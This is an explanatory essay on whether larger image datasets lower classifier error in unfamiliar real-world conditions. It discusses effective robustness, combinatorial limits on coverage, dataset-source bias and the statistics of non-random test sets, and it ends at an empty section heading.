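# Do larger image datasets reduce error in unseen real-world conditions?

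## What the question asks and how it is measured

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "bicycle". Developers give it a collection of pictures labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. People then use the classifier on pictures from other sources, such as a car's camera or a hospital's scanner. Image collections have grown enormously since 2012. Whether larger collections lead to fewer mistakes on pictures from these other sources depends a good deal on what "larger" means.

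Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, trained a standard neural network, ResNet-18, on daytime photographs of ten classes of common object, with 1,000 photographs per class. They then tested it on new photographs, 300 per class by day and 300 by night. The network named the object correctly in 80.4% of the daytime photographs and 48.3% of the night-time ones, so its error rate rose from about one in five to about one in two. Guessing would score 10%, so the network still did much better than chance at night. *IA-CLAHE* (2026), a paper on improving image contrast, gives accuracies of 81.2% by day and 50.1% by night for the same set-up.

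The photographs came from three older collections, and people may photograph different things at night or frame them differently, so darkness may not explain all of that gap. Lengyel and colleagues also ran a version with computer-rendered objects in which only the lighting changed. Accuracy still fell quickly as the lighting differed more from that in the training images.

### Error, population and shift

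The pictures a model learns from are its training set. A test set is a separate collection of pictures, with known answers, on which developers count the model's mistakes. They want to know the generalisation error, which is the rate at which the trained model errs on new images from a stated population. The population must be stated because the network above has one generalisation error for daytime photographs and another for night-time ones, and its overall error depends on the share of photographs taken at night.

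Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the usual definitions. Let D be the population, f the model, x an image and y its correct label. The generalisation error is

L_D(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this, since it would take every image in the population. Developers compute the error on a test set S instead:

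L_S(f) = (images in S that f gets wrong) / (images in S).

Inferring L_D from L_S requires assuming that the images in S are independent draws from D. Each image must be drawn at random from the population, and drawing one must not affect which others are drawn. Developers normally assume that the training images also come from D, which is why they expect what the model learned to apply to other images from D.

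If the assumption holds, the 95% margin of error for n test images and an error rate e is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). For 10,000 images, that is at most one percentage point either way, the figure Recht and colleagues give. For the 3,000 night-time photographs, it is under two points, so random variation in the sample cannot explain a 32-point gap.

ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of the research on this question, shows how developers try to satisfy the assumption. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers queried Flickr and other search engines for each of 1,000 categories and paid online workers to check the results. They took about 1.2 million training images from the existing ImageNet, gathered more by the same method, and split the new ones at random into 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. Because the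 split was random, the validation and test sets come from the same population. Whether the training images match them depends on the method having stayed the same. The population consists of photographs that search engines returned for these queries and workers approved, and nobody chose it to resemble the places where a classifier would later be used.

Those places, with their cameras, lighting, objects and people, are the deployment conditions. A distribution shift is any difference between the mix of images in training and the mix that comes later. Test images from the same source and mix as the training images are in-distribution, and those from a different source or mix are out-of-distribution. A domain is a group of images that share a source or style, such as sketches or one hospital's scans. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example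 of a network trained on clean, sunny images that performs poorly in the rain.

A shift does not always reduce accuracy, though. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks, includes a test with photographs taken from cars. The training set had about 65,000 images, roughly half of them taken by day, and the test set had no daytime images. Yet accuracy was slightly higher on this test set than on a mixed set of day and non-day images. The task differs from the ten-object one, so the comparison is loose. An obvious possible explanation is that darkness was a covered condition in the car photographs, meaning one that occurs at least sometimes in the source of the training images, while it never occurred in the ten-object training set.

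### Training a model and estimating its error

A little arithmetic helps here. Split the deployment conditions into kinds, and the overall error is a weighted sum:

overall error = Σ (share of images in condition c) × (error rate in condition c).

Lengyel and colleagues report error rates of 19.6% by day and 51.7% by night. If 30% of the pictures in use were taken at night, the overall error would be 0.7 × 19.6 + 0.3 × 51.7, or about 29%. A developer who had only daytime test pictures would report an error under 20%.

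People use image collections both to train models and to estimate their error, and a collection may suit one purpose but not the other. Training is meant to lower the error rates in the formula, so the collection must contain enough pictures of each condition for the model to learn from, though the exact proportions may not matter much. Estimating error requires the whole sum, so the shares must be right too. The collection must therefore be representative, meaning that the features that affect the model's accuracy occur as often as they do in deployment.

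Suppose half the pictures in a collection show night scenes, but only one in ten of the scenes the system will face is at night. The collection may be excellent for training, but as a test set it would overstate the day-trained network's error, giving 35.7% when the true figure is 22.8%. Adding more pictures in the same half-and-half mix would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at 35.7%.

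### More of the same, or something new

"Enlarging" a collection is ambiguous as well. It can mean drawing more images from the same source, or adding images from a new one.

The clearest example of drawing more from one source is *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. They gathered 100 billion images with accompanying text from the web, then made smaller versions from random samples of 10% and 1%, so the mix is the same at every size apart from chance variation. Among the less common languages they tracked, the rarest made up 0.001% of the data, or about 10,000 examples in the billion-image version and about a million in the full one. Sampling more from one source can therefore help a lot with a condition that is rare in it, but adds no examples of a condition that is absent.

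Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, tested classifiers on Indian traffic signs at night. A classifier trained only on daytime images got 71.6% right, and adding an equal number of nighttime images raised this to 92.5%. They present the equal sizes as a control for the amount of data, but the combined set is twice as large as the daytime set, and they did not test a daytime set of that size. Training on nighttime images alone gave 96.4%, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the content of the new images rather than their number.

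Most real growth in image collections mixes the two kinds, so it is hard to tell which kind helped. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, found that more data kept improving their models, whereas an earlier team that trained on 100 million pictures had seen performance at locating objects level off. Sun and colleagues noted that the earlier pictures all came from Flickr, while theirs came from all over the web and were more varied, but they thought the earlier team's smaller networks were a more important reason for the difference.

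### How far the collections have grown

The usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images. Later collections dwarf it.

| Collection | Year | Size | Multiple of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (challenge training set) | 2012 | 1.28 million images | 1 |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million images | about 230 |
| CLIP's training data | 2021 | 400 million image-text pairs | about 310 |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5 billion image-text pairs | about 3,900 |
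| WebLI | 2022 | 10 billion image-text pairs | about 7,800 |
| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion image-text pairs | about 78,000 |

Labelling methods and accuracy changed along with dataset size. For ImageNet, several people voted on each picture, and checks found that 99.7% of the labels were correct. For JFT-300M, Google's internal collection, software used web signals to assign labels from 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of the labels are wrong. The categories also vary widely in size. Sun and colleagues counted more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

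From CLIP onwards, the collections in the table have no category labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects would not dominate. In training, CLIP learns to match each image in a batch to its text. To classify a new image, it compares the image with the name of each candidate class and chooses the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

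### Test sets that differ from ImageNet

To study shift, researchers have built test sets that keep ImageNet's categories, or some of them, and change the pictures. Five come up again and again:

- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's own procedure as closely as they could, though models still score lower on it.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong.
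- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept photographs only.
- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, mostly from Google image searches, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
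- ObjectNet: photographs of objects in odd positions and from unusual angles, with 113 classes that overlap ImageNet's.

Researchers still commonly use these test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses all of them except ObjectNet. The sets differ in how far they depart from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, note that many researchers count ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution. ImageNet-A's makers, by contrast, selected images for difficulty. For dragonflies alone, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, discarded those the network classified correctly, and ended up with 80. A score on such a set is useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate how often a model will err in any particular setting.

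### Effective robustness

Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard ImageNet test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points to the shift and A loses only 5. The example comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who wanted a measure that separates resistance to shift from general accuracy. They compare each model with what ordinary models of the same standard accuracy achieve:

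ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here ρ is the model's effective robustness, acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The term β is the accuracy on the shifted test predicted by the trend among a reference group of 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training.

For ImageNet-V2, a line that Recht and colleagues fitted can stand in for β: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. It predicts 68.6% for a model that scores 80% on the original test. If the shifted test in the example were ImageNet-V2, A's effective robustness would be 75 − 68.6, or 6.4 points. For B the line predicts 79.7%, so B's would be −3.7. (B's figure is rough. No model in the fit scored above 83%, and Taori and colleagues fit their own line on a log-odds scale, which behaves better near 100%.)

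Effective robustness is easily confused with error in new conditions. Suppose a larger training set raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80% on the original test and from 57.5% to 68.6% on ImageNet-V2, so that the model stays exactly on the line. Its error on the new images falls by 11 points, but its effective robustness stays at zero. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that the extra data added no effective robustness or that it greatly reduced error on shifted images.

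A network can also have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than one trained normally. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. On a test made of neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of network without the special training. Anyone who has to use the system would prefer the ordinary network, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces.

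Papers define "effective robustness" in different ways. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. That ratio is simpler, but it does not remove the effect of general accuracy. On the line for ImageNet-V2, an ordinary model with 60% standard accuracy has a ratio of 0.77 and one with 80% has a ratio of 0.86, though neither does better than its standard accuracy predicts. Below, effective robustness means the difference ρ.

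Even ρ depends on which models serve as the baseline. The baseline models here were trained on ImageNet, so sketches are out-of-distribution for them. CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are fairly common. Mayilvahanan and colleagues observe that the shifted test sets were labeled "out-of-distribution" by comparison with ImageNet, and may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on web-scale data. A high ρ for such a model could mean that it handles images unlike its training data well, or that the test images were closer to its training data than to ImageNet.

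## The case that no image collection can cover the visual world

Web collections contain sketches, night scenes and much else that ImageNet lacks, but Yuille and Liu (2018) argued in *Deep Nets* that for many tasks no collection could be big enough to cover nearly everything, because there are far too many possible images. Theirs is an opinion paper, and they describe this part as speculative, but they do quantify the problem.

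### Counting the images of one object

Imagine a computer-graphics program that draws a single object. It has 13 settings, for things like the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the number of possible images is

1,000^13 = 10^39.

WebLI-100B, the largest collection in the table above, has 10^11 images. Even if every one showed this object, the collection would hold only one in 10^28 of the possibilities. The count also ignores that other things can hide parts of the object, that the background can change, and that a scene can contain many objects in any arrangement. Yuille and Liu conclude that for many real-world tasks, especially those that involve people moving in video, a collection would have to be exponentially large. They think this defeats testing as well as training. In a shorter version, *Limitations of Deep Learning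 for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, published in The Gradient, they suggest looking at worst cases instead of averages.

They saw early signs of the problem in mistakes networks were already making. When researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars. Early captioning datasets showed giraffes only near trees, and models trained on them failed to mention giraffes in pictures without trees, even when the giraffe was the most prominent thing there. When a sofa detector was tested on computer-rendered scenes, its average precision (a score that rewards finding the sofas and penalises false alarms) ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. From one side, it fell from 1.0 to 0.1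 when the camera's elevation rose from 30 to 60 degrees.

These examples do not show how often networks fail. The sofa detector may have been trained on few images of sofas from above, in which case its failure came from one rare viewpoint and had little to do with the 10^39 combinations. The monkey with the guitar supports the argument better, since monkeys and jungles may both have been familiar and only the combination new.

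Yuille and Liu make an exception for medical images because context varies much less inside the body. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum. They expected networks to be extremely successful on medical images, and later hospital studies tested that prediction.

### How many pictures can people tell apart?

Many of the 10^39 images may look the same to a person. Pavlidis (2009), in *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, had already tried to allow for this. He divided a picture into a grid of square blocks and either left each block empty or put a sea creature in it, giving each block five possible states. A 9-by-9 grid gives 5^81, or more than 10^56, pictures, all of which make sense to a viewer. A 6-by-6 grid gives 5^36, or about 1.5 × 10^25. When Pavlidis showed people two 6-by-6 pictures that differed in one block, they found the difference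 within a few seconds. He therefore took 10^25 as a very conservative lower bound on the number of discernible images.

In an earlier draft, first posted in 2008, Pavlidis allowed only two states per block and got a lower bound of about 64 billion discernible images, fewer than WebLI-100B now contains. He suggested in that draft that the true number could be 10^36 or more. The much larger figures in the two drafts, such as 10^400 and 10^800, are for all pictures that make sense, including those that people cannot tell apart.

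Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, quote the 5^36 figure and point out that the full ImageNet, with 14 million images, is 18 orders of magnitude smaller. They also repeat an error by Pavlidis, who gives the number of 32-by-32 images with three bits per pixel as 2^3072, or about 10^300. The correct value of 2^3072 is about 10^925. The error doesn't affect his argument, because nearly all of those images are noise and he sets them aside.

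A bigger worry is that all 10^25 pictures show the same few creatures on the same grid, so a program that examined one block at a time would have to recognise only five things.

### Large populations and small samples

The size of a population does not determine how large a sample has to be, because it does not appear in the formula for the margin of error given earlier. Ten thousand images drawn at random would measure a model's error to within one percentage point whether the population were ten million or 10^39. Yuille and Liu's claim that no dataset can easily represent the set of real-world images therefore does not follow from their premise that the set is infinitely large.

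Something similar is true of training. Yuille and Liu mention a family of theorems, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, about how many training examples guarantee a low error. In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a finite list of rules, at least one of which is always right, and picks one that makes no mistakes on the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new images from the same population is then at most ε, provided that

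n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here n is the number of training images and |H| is the number of rules on the list. For 2^1000 rules, an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence, about 70,000 images are enough, whether the population contains a million images or 10^39. The variety of rules that the learner might choose matters, and the number of images in the world does not. (Such guarantees are too loose to predict how real networks behave. As Tsotsos and Luo note, they tend to ask for more examples than any single application needs.)

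But both formulas concern average error, and a random sample can measure the average well while missing a rare danger. Yuille and Liu give the example of a baby sitting in the road. A larger collection helps with such rare conditions because it is more likely to include them. If one road scene in a million contained a baby, a random collection of a million scenes would have a 37% chance of containing none, while a collection of ten million would have less than a 0.01% chance.

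### The missing premise

The figure of 10^39 is relevant only if a network must see combinations of settings, not just each setting's values. If a learner could work out the effect of each of the 13 settings separately, it would need to see only 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values. Every image shows one value of each setting, so a thousand well-chosen images could show them all, and 14,000 random images almost certainly would.

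Many cases are possible between these extremes. For instance, the effect of lighting may depend on texture, so the learner might need examples that combine two, three or four values.

| What the learner must see | Number of cases | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of every setting | 13,000 | at least 1,000 |
| Every pair of values from two settings | 78 million | at least 1 million |
| Every group of three | 286 billion | at least 1 billion |
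| Every group of four | 715 trillion | at least 1 trillion |
| Every full combination | 10^39 | 10^39 |

Today's largest image collections are big enough to cover pairs and perhaps groups of three, but only for one object and only if the images are carefully chosen. They are too small to cover groups of four.

The total also depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 values per setting, and neighbouring values will often produce nearly identical pictures. With seven values per setting there would be about 97 billion combinations, roughly the size of WebLI-100B. But a second object with 13 settings of its own would raise the number to about 10^22.

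People show that a learner can manage without seeing all the combinations. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about 10^9 images a year, at 30 per second. That makes 2 × 10^10 over 20 years, fewer than WebLI-100B contains, yet people cope well with unfamiliar scenes. Yuille and Liu note this ability themselves. They favour "compositional" models, which build objects and scenes from parts according to learned rules, and they expect these models to handle combinations absent from training. So even on their view, the number of possible images is a problem only for some kinds of learner.

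The argument therefore needs a premise about how networks learn, which Yuille and Liu supply earlier in their paper. They suggest thinking of a network as a "dictionary of templates", or stored image patterns, that can represent an enormous variety of patterns and interpolate between them but "cannot extrapolate much beyond" what it has seen. They call it an open issue whether networks can learn features that "factorize" visual properties, for example by representing an object's shape separately from the light falling on it. If networks can't do this at all, the combinatorial argument is very strong. If they can do it even roughly, the number of images needed may be many orders of magnitude below 10^39. Counting can't settle which is true, but experiments that withhold particular combinations from training can.

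### A missing colour

Tsotsos and Luo imagine a world small enough to photograph completely, in which a machine sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt under fixed lighting and a fixed overhead camera. They count 6,800 different bricks (including colour variations), three ways for a brick to land and 72 orientations, which makes 1,468,800 images. They assume that a network trains on all of these images and that its error rate is below 0.000018, the rate at which newly made bricks fail to meet the company's standards. They then suppose that the training set lacks one value of one attribute, such as one of the six standard colours, and ask what the network would have to do to meet the same target.

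If the six colours are equally common, the missing one accounts for 244,800 images. The target allows about 26 mistakes in the whole set, so even if the network made no mistakes on the other five colours, it could make only about one mistake per 9,000 images of the colour it had never seen.

Whether this is possible depends partly on what customers order. To pick out all the flat plates of a certain size, the network could ignore colour, so it might recognise a blue plate without having seen a blue brick. But if a customer ordered all the blue bricks, it would have to correctly label a colour it had no examples of. Tsotsos and Luo conclude that a network may be unable to recover colours, or poses that tilt a brick out of the image plane, if they are underrepresented in training. They add that partial success is useful only if the application can tolerate the remaining errors.

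The thought experiment did not involve training a network, so it can only show what success would require. It still helps separate the number of possible images from the gaps in a collection. Here the number is modest by current standards, and the difficulty comes entirely from the gaps.

### Between the training images or beyond them

If networks can interpolate but not extrapolate, it matters whether a new image lies between the training images or beyond them. One common definition uses geometry. An image with d pixel values is a point in a space of d dimensions. The convex hull of the training images x₁, …, xₙ consists of all their weighted averages:

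x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

The convex hull of two images is the line segment between them, and that of three is usually a triangle. A new image counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiments that when data have more than 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the convex hull of existing samples. Even small images have thousands of dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) discusses the easiest case, in which dimensions outnumber images. The hull is then a flat slice of the space, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will practically always miss it. Adding images helps very slowly. To fill a cube in 100 dimensions, a hull needs a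 point at each of the cube's 2^100 corners, or about 10^30 points.

This doesn't support Yuille and Liu, because ordinary new photographs from the same source as the training set also lie outside the hull, and networks often do well on those. The network in Lengyel and colleagues' day-and-night experiment learned from 10,000 photographs, while a colour picture of just 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. The new daytime and night-time photographs were therefore almost certainly all outside the hull, so being outside it can't explain why the network did far better on the daytime ones.

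Balestriero and colleagues likewise say their results challenge this definition as an indicator of how well a model generalises. The results also do not show that networks can handle new conditions, since the definition puts an ordinary new photograph in the same category as a very strange one.

Distance from the training images seems to be more informative than whether an image falls inside their hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, were outside the hull but not too far outside. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found that most test samples were inside the hull when measured in the last hidden layer, the set of numbers a network computes just before its answer. It also found that closeness to the training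 samples was a better guide to accuracy than being inside the hull. If the template view is right, it must therefore be about the features a network computes, not raw pixels. A collection would need to contain images close enough, in those features, to the ones the system will be used on.

### The mark of the source

The sampling formulas assume that images are drawn at random from the conditions in which a model will be used, but real collections come from particular websites, search queries and filters. If two collections were random samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one an image came from.

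In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a classifier could tell which collection an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, and it identified the source of 39% of new images correctly, against 8% for guessing. Because some of the collections had different aims, they also tried cropped pictures of cars from five of them. The classifier got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures in Caltech-101 were skewed strongly toward side views, for example, and those in ImageNet toward racing cars.

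To see whether such differences affect recognition, they trained a car classifier on each of six collections, using the same number of images each time. The average precision was 53.4% on a classifier's own collection and 27.5% on the others, but the size of the drop varied widely. Precision fell from 96.9% to 26.7% for the classifier trained on Caltech-101, but only from 35.2% to 32.6% for the one trained on PASCAL, another older collection. When the task was to find people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections than on its own, apparently because two of them were easy. These comparisons reflect the difficulty of the test sets as well as how closely they match the training data.

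The problem persists with far more than the 2,500 training images that each of those car classifiers had. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million from the internet) and DataComp (a billion from a crawl of the web). A network trained on a million images from each correctly classified 84.7% of new images by source, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Across all 20 combinations of three collections from a group of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the first three collections. As a check, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, and the network did no better than chance on new images.

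The newer network was far more capable, had a thousand times as many examples of each collection and chose among three sources instead of twelve, so the rise from 39% to 84.7% does not mean that collections have become more biased. But making collections larger has clearly not made them alike.

Some of the 84.7% accuracy may have little to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that collections differ in typical image size and resizing everything to a common size leaves faint traces. They gave three networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they shrank real images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy dropped from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also used a program to sort the images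 into three groups by content, without giving it the source labels. The groups matched the sources 46.95% of the time, which they call near chance.

The criticism of the headline figure is a good one, but the datasets still differ in content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced each image with a caption written by a language model. A classifier given only the captions identified the source correctly 63.8% of the time with short captions and 66.1% with long ones. Traces of resizing seem unlikely to explain much of that accuracy. Sorting images without labels picks up only the main groupings and can miss smaller differences. Even so, among the images their program matched to the right source, Saleknia and Sabokrou found mostly people and indoor scenes from CC, commercial-looking pictures from DataComp and outdoor scenes from YFCC.

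The same is true of medical images. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained a network to identify which of four collections a chest X-ray came from. It scored 99.28%, even after they cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the corners where machine markings usually appear.

Two image collections with different mixes of content can't both be representative of the same deployment conditions, however large they are. Models trained on them may still do well, since some of the differences may not matter for the task.

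In their last experiment, Liu and He trained one network without labels on each of six image collections and measured its loss, where lower is better, on images from all six. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best. They then trained a network on the same total number of images, drawn equally from the six. It had the lowest average loss, at 1.871 against 1.912 for the best single collection, but on each collection it still did worse than the network trained on that collection alone.

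## The case that a larger test set does not show how a system will perform

Image collections differ so much by source that a model's score on one of them also depends on where the images came from. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) conclude that for most applications of computer vision, no test set will ever be large enough to establish how often a model will err. Unlike Yuille and Liu's counting argument, theirs doesn't need a premise about how networks learn, because it is about how people gather images. Even if a network could learn everything it needed from a modest collection, Goldman and Tsotsos think its developers could not confirm that it had with an ordinary test set.

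### Test sets as quota samples

In a random sample, chance decides which members of a population are included. In a quota sample, the organiser divides the population into groups, decides how many members to take from each, and takes whichever are easiest to get. For example, an interviewer might stop passers-by until she has questioned 50 women under 30.

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that people who build image collections do the same. They choose categories, usually fix a number of images for each, and fill the categories from search engines or with their own cameras. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 categories, although people don't see all those kinds of object equally often, and every image is one that somebody chose to take and put online. Some newer collections also control for factors such as skin tone, lighting or weather, but within each group the builders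 still take what they can find.

A quota sample can give the right answer if four conditions hold. For images, they come to this:

- The categories account for whatever makes people likelier to collect some images than others.
- Within each category, the choice is close to random.
- The builders know from a reliable outside source how common each category is.
- Images that nobody would ever collect are about as hard for the model as the ones people do collect.

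Pollsters can't check the last condition, because they can't interview people who never answer. Developers are slightly better off, since they can often photograph a scene that nobody would have uploaded.

Quota samples have a poor record in surveys. Goldman and Tsotsos cite the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who showed in 1934 that a hand-picked sample of Italian towns gave unsatisfactory results for characteristics its designers had not controlled. An early comparison found that quota and random samples gave similar answers, but many people in the random sample had not responded. When later researchers got higher response rates, the two methods gave different answers.

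Goldman and Tsotsos allow exceptions. A hospital could test a model on every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, those images would serve as a random sample of those the model will process there. To apply the result to a neighbouring hospital, the developers would have to assume that its X-rays are similar.

### Meng's identity

To work out how much damage non-random selection does, Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Meng, a statistician, wanted to know when to trust a small, careful survey over a set of records that covers most of the population but that nobody sampled at random. Applied to a test set, his formula is

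measured accuracy − true accuracy = c × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that the test set contains, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's success across the population, which is √(a(1 − a)) if the true accuracy is a. The correlation c is between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right, calculated over every image in the population. If c is positive, the test set over-represents images the model gets right, and the measured accuracy is too high.

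The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any test set with correct labels, however its builders chose the images. The gap between the two accuracies equals the covariance of inclusion and success, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term.

Random sampling keeps c small, typically about 1/√N for a population of N images. If the test set of n images is a small part of that population, the middle term is about √(N/n). N cancels when the terms are multiplied, which leaves an error of about σ/√n, as in the usual margin-of-error formula. This is why ten thousand random images are enough for a population of any size. If the selection isn't random, c may not be this small, and no one can estimate it from the test set alone because the test set contains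 none of the excluded images.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting a voting preference. With a correlation of that size, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on about 400 people chosen at random.

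A correlation as small as −0.005 is easier to judge as a difference in response rates. Suppose the race is tied and 1% of voters respond. The correlation is −0.005 if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters respond. His supporters are then about 10% less likely to respond, which seems plausible, and the survey puts his support at 47.5% instead of 50%.

### When 250,000 people are worth ten

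In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared two large surveys with official vaccination figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In early 2021, a survey run through Facebook was asking about 250,000 US adults a week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination, and a Census Bureau survey was asking about 75,000 at a time. By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey by 14.

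A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The official figure fell within the survey's 95% margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week's 250,000 responses to the Facebook survey in April were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

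The error came partly from who responded. In late March, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had weighted the responses by age and gender. This group was also less likely to be vaccinated. Weighting by education would not have removed all of the error, because the Census Bureau did that and was still far off. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure.

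The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), agreed in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but said its critics had judged it by the wrong task, because it was built to follow trends and compare places. They calculated that ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have taken nearly 4,000 random respondents in late March, when its ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. A bias that is similar in every state mostly cancels out when states are compared. Bradley and colleagues point out that bias still affected comparisons over time, as both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

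Researchers mostly use image test sets to compare models. A test set could be nearly useless for estimating a model's error rate and still reliably show which of two models is better.

### A billion images worth about twenty

Suppose a model gets 80% of the images in deployment right. Suppose also that an image it gets wrong is half as likely to end up in the test set as one it gets right, perhaps because people delete dark or blurred photographs. Out of every 1,000 images in deployment, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. If collectors pick up 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, they have 80 images the model gets right and 10 it gets wrong. The measured accuracy is

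80 / (80 + 10) = 88.9%.

If they collected images at a tenth or a thousandth of these rates, both numbers would shrink in proportion and the result would still be 88.9%. More images reduce the random variation around 88.9%, but they don't bring the figure closer to 80%.

The typical error of a random sample of n images is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which equals 8.9 percentage points when n is about 20. By this measure, the test set is about as accurate as 20 random images, even if it contains a billion. But the usual formula would give a billion images a margin of error of 0.002 percentage points around the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a mistaken result.

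The inclusion ratio in this example is 2, meaning that an image the model gets right is twice as likely to enter the test set as one it gets wrong. Ratios of this size could also explain the overestimates in the vaccination surveys. If the true vaccination rate were 60% and everyone answered truthfully, vaccinated people would have to be about 2.2 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people to produce an overestimate of 17 percentage points.

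The ratio can also be below 1. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network got wrong, so for that network the ratio is zero. Goldman and Tsotsos write that accuracy on non-random test sets overestimates true accuracy, which may usually be true but is not mathematically necessary.

### Does a test set need half the population?

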